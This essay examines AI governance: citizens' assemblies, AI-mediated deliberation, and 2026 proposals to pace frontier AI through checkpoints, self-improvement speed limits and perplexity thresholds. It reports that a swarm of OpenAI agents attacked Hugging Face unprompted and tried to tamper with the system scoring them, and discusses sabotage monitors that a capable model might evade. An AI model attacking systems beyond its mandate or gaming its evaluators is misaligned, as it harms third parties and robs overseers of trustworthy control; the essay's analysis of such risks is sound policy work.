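In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first guesses.

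Groups do much worse when each member knows something different. In a common test, researchers split up the facts about several job candidates so that each member's share favours the wrong one. The group can find the best candidate by pooling its information, but members mostly discuss what they all already know. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that these groups were eight times less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members had all the facts.

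Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups made better decisions when their members disagreed at the start, even if nobody began with the right answer. So an assembly needs members who disagree and a chair who draws out information that only one of them has. On AI, the people with the crucial facts may be a few employees of one company, who won't take part unless somebody invites them.

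The tasks in these experiments also had right answers. Nobody can check in the same way whether an assembly has chosen the right limits on creating digital minds.

### Hearing from the people at risk

In the summer of 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one species into another. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared an epidemic. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents. The board included a public health nurse, a nun and an engineer, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under the federal safety rules, with some additions.

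The council passed this law in February 1977. It closed a gap that mattered to nearby residents, because it covered everyone in the city, including private companies, while the federal rules bound only institutions that took federal research money.

Observer credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry that now fills the city's Kendall Square. One city's experience can't show that the rules were the cause, especially when the city also has Harvard and MIT. The board's safeguards were also close to what scientists had already recommended, which suggests that lay people can handle a technical subject, but also that the board changed less than the story implies.

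*Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) reviewed the research and added new data on 460 constitutions. Those that had gone to a referendum were more likely to contain almost every kind of right. The paper also cites Jennifer Widner's comparison of violence before and five years after ratification. Where elected representatives had debated the constitution, violence fell in about 42% of cases and rose in about 23%. Where the executive had appointed the constitution-making body, it fell in 24% and rose in about 40%.

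The open process may not have caused these differences. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that leaders who have already agreed to make peace and share power are also more likely to let the public take part.

### Winning compliance

Uganda consulted its citizens extensively before adopting its 1995 constitution. Devra Moehler found that those who had taken part were no more likely to support it than those who hadn't. Support depended more on what local elites thought and on whether people backed the ruling movement. Thailand's 1997 constitution was also written with broad public participation, but a coup ended it in 2006 with little protest. The constitutions of Germany and Japan have lasted, although foreign powers or small elites shaped them.

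A field experiment by Benjamin Olken (2010) gives the claim better support. He randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either by a direct vote or at the usual meetings of local leaders. The villages chose much the same projects either way, but people in the villages that voted were far more satisfied and said they were more willing to contribute. However, the villagers voted rather than deliberated, and they were choosing only local projects such as a road or a well.

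Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount (2008), in *The Citizen as Founder*, found only "limited support" for the view that letting the public ratify a constitution makes it more legitimate and durable. Agreement among the powerful may matter at least as much. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) presents statistical evidence that inclusive agreements among political elites improve liberal democracy in a new constitution's early years. Rules on the most capable AI would mainly bind a few companies and governments, so an assembly could please the public and still fail to win the agreement of those who must comply.

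### Does slower drafting last longer?

Ginsburg and colleagues found start and end dates for 148 constitutions. These took 16 months to make on average, but half took ten months or less. American officials drafted the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in little over a week, and the whole process took eight months. In 1938, Romania finished a constitution 15 days after announcing a commission to draft it. Myanmar's military rulers spent 17 years on theirs.

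From what they had seen, very fast and very slow drafting both seemed to occur mainly in non-democracies. The public has no time to organise during a very fast process and loses interest in a very slow one. They didn't test whether constitutions drafted more slowly last longer. Their examples don't suggest a simple rule, since Japan's quickly drafted constitution is still in force, while Myanmar's army seized power again ten years after the country's slowly drafted one took effect.

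Constitutions reportedly last longer in democracies where the public elected the drafting assembly or voted on the result. This finding is some evidence for participation, but not for slowness itself. Even a careful constitution seldom comes close to lock-in. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, which is equivalent to a 3.6% chance of ending each year.

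The political theorist Jon Elster suggests a process shaped like an hourglass, in which the public takes part widely at the start, through hearings, and at the end, through a vote. In between, a small group drafts in private, where members can make concessions without trying to impress their supporters. The drafting of Spain's 1978 constitution came close to this. The process also saves time, because nobody has to negotiate each sentence in public.

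### Citizens' forums on AI

In 2019, researchers convened two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester to help Britain's data protection regulator. Each jury had 18 people, selected to resemble the wider population, and met for five days. They considered what to do when the most accurate AI system can't explain its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their views in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions. This was a modest success, on a clear question that an official wanted answered.

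Belgium held a larger panel while it chaired the Council of the European Union in 2024. Sixty randomly selected residents spent three weekends between February and April discussing how Europe should use and govern AI. They produced recommendations for European leaders, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the content of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only how officials applied the law or what they did next.

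Companies have paid for the biggest exercises. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots online in small groups. By the end, most participants in every country thought it acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations or seem human, as long as users knew about it. In late 2025, the Stanford lab ran a similar forum on AI agents for several companies. About 500 people from the United States and India took part in the forum, which could only advise the companies. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wanted more control over medical or financial decisions, such as the chance to approve an action first. Support grew for agents that adapt to local customs, if they ask users about those customs instead of guessing.

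Deliberation can change opinions much more than this. At a four-day meeting of 523 American voters in 2019, also organised with the Stanford lab, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%. Opinions on the pace of AI could also shift in either direction, so the polls are a poor guide to what people would conclude after deliberating. The company forums don't show this either, because participants were asked how chatbots and agents should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones.

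### Two timetables

Scientists and officials wrote rules for recombinant DNA in under two years. The European Union has needed far longer for AI.

| Stage | Recombinant DNA in the United States | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1974: leading scientists call for a moratorium on some experiments | April 2021: the European Commission proposes the law |
| Main debate | February 1975: conference at Asilomar, California | December 2022 and June 2023: member states, then Parliament, adopt positions |
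| Decision | June 1976: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues guidelines | December 2023: political agreement. August 2024: the law enters into force |
| Main duties apply | June 1976 | First planned for August 2026 and August 2027, now December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Time from start to main duties | 23 months | 6 years 7 months, and 7 years 3 months |

The main duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The December 2027 date applies to those used in areas such as hiring and credit, and the later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, an amending law postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI had already taken effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025.

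NIH had an easier job than the EU, where twenty-seven countries had to compromise on an AI Act that covers everything from toys to policing. NIH paid for much of the research, so it could threaten to withdraw grants, and its guidelines needed no vote in Congress. The experiments took place in a fairly small number of laboratories, whose scientists mostly knew each other, and there was no industry yet to lobby against the rules. The organisers at Asilomar also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

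Still, the moratorium probably mattered most. Scientists had agreed not to do the riskiest experiments until there were rules, so every month of argument held up their own work. AI companies could keep building while the EU negotiated, so a long negotiation did little to delay them. The DNA guidelines were also easy to change. NIH began relaxing them in 1978, when the dangers looked smaller than people had feared.

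One drawback of Asilomar's speed was that the scientists decided most of the substance among themselves, and Cambridge had its public quarrel the same summer the guidelines came out. The EU's slowness had one benefit. Its 2021 proposal contained no special rules for general-purpose models, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had time to add rules for the systems that now matter most, which a law finished in 2022 would have missed.

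That was partly luck, and the next surprise may come after lawmakers have voted. In an IMF essay from December 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman warned that rules passed today may not be relevant in a few months. The postponement from August 2026 to December 2027 alone is long enough for METR's time horizon to grow about fourteenfold at its recent rate.

A former chief of staff at the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments create new bodies quickly in a crisis. One of her examples is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in November 1974, 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. But those governments already shared an interest in securing oil, and they didn't consult the public or have to persuade the oil exporters to join.

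### An assembly on the pace of AI

Rules from one country or bloc can't settle how fast everyone develops AI. After Amodei's call for pacing, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global citizens' assembly independent of the companies and national governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) starts from two races, one between American companies and one between the United States and China. Fear of China is the companies' main excuse for resisting binding rules at home, so ending the race between countries would weaken the companies' case for racing each other.

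She and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only for fear that another will. In the same way, each company or country would rather have a safe, shared slowdown than a lead that might ruin everyone, but it races because it expects the others to.

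Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another company races is worth 0. A company with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 40% likely to do so. With five rivals acting independently, it has to be about 83% confident in each of them. At 80% confidence, slowing down is worth only 3.3, so the company races, even though every company would prefer a shared slowdown. If inspections raised its confidence to 95%, slowing down would be worth 7.7.

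This is why Landemore and Tang want assurance rather than a world government. They think assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help with verification. But the companies bring in these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. An assembly that represented humanity's diversity would have no reason to favour any company or country.

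The comparison fails if winning is worth more than sharing. If the value of racing while everyone else slows down is 12 instead of 4, a company should race even if it is certain that the others won't. Some leaders plainly see it that way. Hendrix's article on the polls quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might persuade voters that he is wrong, but someone who wants to be ahead would still have a reason to race even if a trustworthy witness confirmed that the others had slowed down.

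Beijing also might not trust the plan. The Chinese government would have to let randomly chosen citizens speak freely in a body it didn't control, and it might be suspicious of a plan whose co-author represents Taiwan.

Ordinary assembly members also could not check a training run. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They are also badly suited to emergencies, which often need a swift response. They are better at setting norms of safety and responsibility. Evaluators would therefore have to take the measurements, and the assembly would decide what limit to enforce.

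In late 2021, a global assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery deliberated online about climate change for 68 hours. Organisers presented its declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, where it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

Landemore fears that there may not be time for a full global process on AI. The August essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes three stages at different speeds. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of users and publish an interim draft within months. Then people around the world would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI as the facilitator. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify the draft, amend it or replace it. If time ran out before then, there would still be an interim draft.

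The result wouldn't bind anyone legally. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades, and she admits that many signatories violate it daily. That is a slow model for a plan whose main appeal is speed.

### Can AI speed up the talking?

Google DeepMind researchers, including Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker, tested AI as a mediator in a 2024 experiment with several thousand people in Britain. They called their system the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose a draft. Members then criticised the draft, and the language model revised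 it.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. The revised statements also reflected minority criticisms, not just the majority's view. The researchers then repeated the exercise with about 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so 56% isn't a large win. More importantly, members never spoke to each other and heard no expert witnesses. The system is good at finding wording that people can agree on, but that is different from finding errors, because a statement can please everybody by leaving out the one point that somebody got right.

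Later work found that people may not want such a mediator. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) described a deliberation run either by humans or by AI. People were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse, especially if they already had a low opinion of AI. A consultation run by chatbots could therefore lose many of the people whose objections are most important to hear.

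Bias is another problem. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models often had more extreme values than the average respondent, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. A model summarising what people around the world want could tilt the summary towards its own views. She suggests having several models debate and recording their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

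AI can clearly collect answers from many people quickly. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that such tools could let deliberation include more than the usual tens or hundreds of people. But the 81,000 interviews were separate, which makes them closer to a very detailed poll than to deliberation.

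An earlier project shows that public input can be useful without much discussion. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The model they trained on the resulting principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on principles Anthropic had written. This is evidence that the public's principles didn't make the model worse, though less bias on a test doesn't show that the principles were right.

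Some researchers would let AI simulate the citizens in an assembly. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, because it replaces people's participation with an algorithm's representation of them. A simulation might be an inexpensive way to test the questions before a real assembly meets, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody has recorded yet, and its output can't substitute for anyone's consent.

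AI can translate a hundred languages and summarise a day's testimony by the evening, but the members still need as much time as before to read, argue and change their minds.

### Who gains from delay?

A company that is already building can keep going while others deliberate, as the EU's negotiations show. Well-funded lobbyists can also outlast volunteers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to AI laws that governments in London, Brussels and Washington stalled, weakened or shelved. It argues that the public was never the side that turned up organised.

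The best way to deal with slow deliberation is to pause the risky activity until it finishes. Cambridge halted the riskier experiments before deliberating, which gave Harvard a reason to want a prompt answer. A government could do the same with a temporary rule that expires on a fixed date. This works only if the government can stop the activity, which is much harder when the activity can move abroad.

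An assembly can also start before there is a decision to make. Much of its time goes into recruiting members and teaching them the subject, and a standing assembly has already done both by then.

Critics also say that organisers control the outcome, since they write the question and choose the experts. Ginsburg and colleagues cite evidence from the convention that drafted a constitution for the European Union, where the presiding committee and the subcommittees had real power over the agenda. Such control can make the text unrepresentative even when the assembly's members are representative. Selection is imperfect too. In 2019, the organisers of Britain's climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 6% of them produced a volunteer. The organisers could balance the final 110 members by age and education, but they could not correct for the fact that all of them were willing to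 give up several weekends.

Letting opposing sides choose some of the witnesses would help. Belgium's German-speaking community has gone further. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has picked the topics for its citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations. Such a council could raise the question of pace in AI, which a company's own forum is unlikely to do.

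Governments can still ignore a citizens' assembly's recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. In Canada, assemblies on democratic expression recommended a regulator for digital services, but the government's bill to create a similar regulator lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Ireland did act on its citizens' assembly's 2017 recommendation to legalise abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the issue, and it went to a referendum that politicians couldn't quietly drop, in which 66% of voters approved the change the following year.

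*AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to short-lived assemblies and too little to enduring publics, the groups through which citizens influence what others do. A union or a church can keep pressing a government for years, whereas an assembly disbands after its last weekend, leaving nobody to object if the government ignores its report.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a design that would meet several of these objections. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from drafts by companies, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore all three for a given model, but then it couldn't sell that model to the federal government. The council would therefore have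 influence without a new criminal law or a world authority.

At the current pace, METR's horizon would double more than five times in two years. Frazier would therefore let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reconvene the council if a constitution becomes inadequate. The center would also help compile the training material, with experts from government and industry. The problem of who sets the agenda would therefore remain, and members would need critics from outside government and industry to tell them what the material had left out.

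## Can AI development be slowed to give decisions more time?

Frazier's council would spend three months on its briefing before making any decisions, while AI companies kept building. If public decisions can't go much faster, people could slow AI development instead. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to slow down, and two of the companies held back some of their own work. But the delays they announced lasted weeks, and no law or treaty requires anyone to slow down.

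### From an open letter to an outline for a law

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

The following month, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing down possible, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list made on 28 July, has 1,134 names, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories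 include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The think tank IFP says the letter makes three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that creating the option to control its pace is a good response. Someone who doubts the first claim can still accept the third, because ways to verify a slowdown take time to develop and having the option doesn't commit anyone to using it.

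In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in AI development because AI had begun to help build its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they also tried to interfere with the system that was scoring them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the aims people give it, could greatly reduce the danger.

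His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic took the first step on its own. The second may need help from governments, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can break competition law. Amodei suggested starting the third with bans on uses such as biological weapons, then moving on to safety tests before release, limits on AI that improves itself, and eventually limits on the overall pace of development.

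Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk also agreed, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would protect people from misuse by outsiders, but it wouldn't slow a company that uses its best model in-house to build the next one.

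On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it but warned that even one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

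On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety standards that rise with capability. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people.

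### What the companies held back

| Company and time | What it held back | For how long | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some of the training that prepares its newest models for release | Two weeks | Followed the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Alignment and security |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Altman and Brockman give no length | Safety and security work |
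| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and alignment |
| Anthropic, trial announced in November | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Time for people to study the model |

The August entries come from the companies' own announcements. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will postpone the pretraining run again if its safety and security aren't good enough in January. Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay.

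Six weeks is a short time, in which METR's time horizon grows by about a quarter at its recent rate. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models after September and said they meant to moderate the work rather than stop it, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's index. So the pauses had not visibly slowed the technology by then, though a delay to pretraining in November can't affect the scores until the delayed model comes out.

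Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models at the end of November. This resembles Musk's suggestion and has the same limitation unless Anthropic also restricts its own internal use of the models. The 14-day trial is a small restriction of that kind.

### How a checkpoint would work

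A pause with a fixed end date ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Amodei prefers checkpoints. NDTV Profit describes a system in which a developer whose model reached a defined level of capability would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before the model could be developed further or deployed.

Suppose one checkpoint in a law applies to AI that can finish a month-long research project without help. Before using such a model, a company might have to show that its monitoring software detects when the model sabotages the work. If testers staged 300 sabotage attempts and the software detected them all, that would be fairly good evidence that it misses fewer than 1%, because software that missed 1% would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts. This evidence is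 useful only if the staged attempts resemble what the model would really do, and a capable model may be able to evade the tests.

Somebody then has to judge the evidence and act on it. The two November essays differ most on that point.

| | Amodei's outline for a law | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model, and certain levels of capability | Successive levels of capability |
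| What evidence the developer needs | Risk assessments, outside tests, and safety and security that match the model's capability | Sufficient safeguards, starting with proof that people can still monitor the model |
| Who judges | Government agencies, or outside testers they license | Not specified |
| What happens on failure | The authorities may block training, internal use or release | Not specified |

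Amodei's outline would give the authorities two powers to block a model. The principle on testing would let them stop a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which they would presumably have to demonstrate. The principle on safety standards would let them stop a model that fell short of the standard for its level, so the company would have to show that its model met the standard. Putting the burden on the company protects the public much better when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

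Either power depends on honest evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz supports requiring risk reports but doubts that a law could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own. Embedded evaluators could help because they can see whether a company does what it says in its reports. But he finds that the companies haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

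A checkpoint can also fail by holding up a model indefinitely. If the developer can't prove that the model is safe, and the regulator has no deadline and can't accept partial evidence, the checkpoint becomes a ban that nobody voted for. Some people would welcome a ban, but legislators should decide on it openly.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's fourth principle would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic's 14-day version applies to each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company may use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

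The rule would barely slow development at today's pace. If a company produces a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8% at most. The rule would matter far more if AI took over the research and the cycle shrank to a few weeks. Companies could then produce at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. Amodei calls the rule a speed limit because it sets a minimum time between generations, during which people can examine what they have built.

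In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will reach the level he fears after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days, as in the trial, would add only 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would add roughly 12 to 18 months, which might be enough.

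Even these figures are upper limits, because the company can continue its research with its previous model during the wait. If the new model would double the speed of research, 90 days of work with the old one would equal 45 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait would delay research by only 45 days. At that ratio, the six longer waits would add six to nine months.

The rule also needs to define a "more capable model", and a company could release many small improvements that each fall short of the definition. Safety research is another weak point, because a tool that finds flaws in a model's reasoning may help researchers make the model smarter as well as safer. An evaluator inside the company could probably tell how the researchers were using it, but an inspector who visited once a year probably couldn't.

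### The trouble with perplexity

Altman and Brockman would set their thresholds mainly by perplexity, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then

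perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a model gave the three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

The measure is useful because it gives a single number and takes little computation. It also tends to fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, so a company could estimate before a training run whether the resulting model would cross a threshold.

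Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into pieces that are often smaller than words, and each company divides it differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has about 6.3. Companies could correct for this by counting characters instead of pieces. They would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of everyone's training data, because a model that had memorised it would get an excellent score.

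According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the measure is difficult to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is more serious for a safety threshold, because a company could take a model just below the limit, let it reason for hours and give it better tools, and end up with a far more capable system with the same perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

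A limit on how far AI exceeds people also requires a human score for comparison, and guessing the next word, which is what perplexity measures, is a poor test of human intelligence. Regulators might use perplexity to decide when to examine a model more closely, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether the model is safe. Amodei, who has reason to be critical of a rival's idea, called it a step towards a common measure.

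### What the time was used for

Amodei wrote in September that slowing down would be worthwhile only if companies used the time well. He named four uses: more careful training and monitoring, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and better testing. Anthropic's actions follow this list fairly closely. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. It is also reviewing the data and practice tasks that shape its models' behaviour.

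OpenAI describes the use of its September pause only as "safety and security work".

Neither company has said that it used any of this time for public deliberation about what advanced AI should be for. Altman and Brockman come closest to raising the subject when they write that society must answer the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling this "a very deep question". But they don't say who would ask society, how, or by when. Landemore and Tang's proposed citizens' assembly would be one way to ask.

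The companies don't deserve much blame for this. A firm that has just discovered a flaw in its controls should fix it first, and few people would want Anthropic to run the public debate on its own future. Six weeks is also too short for a serious assembly that hasn't yet recruited its members. Security work can protect later choices too, since a stolen model could be used before anyone has finished deliberating. Still, a series of short technical pauses won't give enough time to decide on aims unless someone else starts deliberating before the first one.

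Some political debate did take place without a pause. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that voters in November's midterm elections showed they were unhappy about AI, and that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Their leaders support a bill on AI, though the White House may resist it. Elections are a crude way to learn what people want from superintelligence, but they change who writes the laws, which an assembly's advice does not do.

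### Washington, Beijing and Meta

Trump opposes a slowdown because China could use it to catch up, and he warns that strict rules would hold back American progress. This argument is serious because slowing down uses up a lead. If American companies are nine months ahead and slow down for six while China continues at full speed, their lead shrinks to three months. A slowdown of more than nine months would give the lead to a government that had made no promises about safety.

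Amodei accepts this reasoning and wants to widen the American lead over China to allow more time for caution. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect models from theft. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already big enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes.

But the measures that give American companies time also give Beijing a reason to distrust the plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Washington of trying to preserve its monopoly and exclude China from governing AI. The suspicion has some basis, since the plan asks China to cooperate on safety while denying it the chips it would need to compete. American officials would be very unlikely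 to accept the same offer from China.

The two governments have begun to cooperate on narrower matters anyway. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends using their wider dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to verify them. A country might share news of an accident even if it would never agree to slow down, because both sides gain from learning about it.

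Mark Zuckerberg doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company holds back its own model when it finds a problem, the industry may not need a common pace, and a company whose model is safe needn't wait for a careless rival. This could work for dangers that a developer can detect and has a reason to prevent. It works less well when the harm falls on other people, or when the developer fears that its rivals won't stop. OpenAI cites that fear as its reason for wanting shared standards, since it paused at "a real competitive cost" without knowing what other companies were doing.

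### Critics who want much more

Other critics think the plans are too weak. Häggström says that someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon should stop the car, and that Amodei offers only to drive slightly slower. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

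Mowshowitz agrees with much of Amodei's outline, including his view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. His main complaint is that Amodei asserts that careful companies can build superintelligence safely but doesn't argue for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but doesn't explain how it would find out. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether a worldwide pause would be desirable. This is a fair request because Amodei's objection about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause, so his answer would show how much his other objections matter to him.

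In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why Amodei should have so much influence over the pace of AI development. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. A general slowdown could protect a leading company from competitors. This conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust a pace set by the companies, but it is a weaker objection to Amodei's November outline, which would let public authorities block Anthropic's own models.

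### How slowing down can backfire

Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar warning when he signed the July letter. A poorly implemented pause could do harm in several ways, and events in 2026 provide some early evidence on each.

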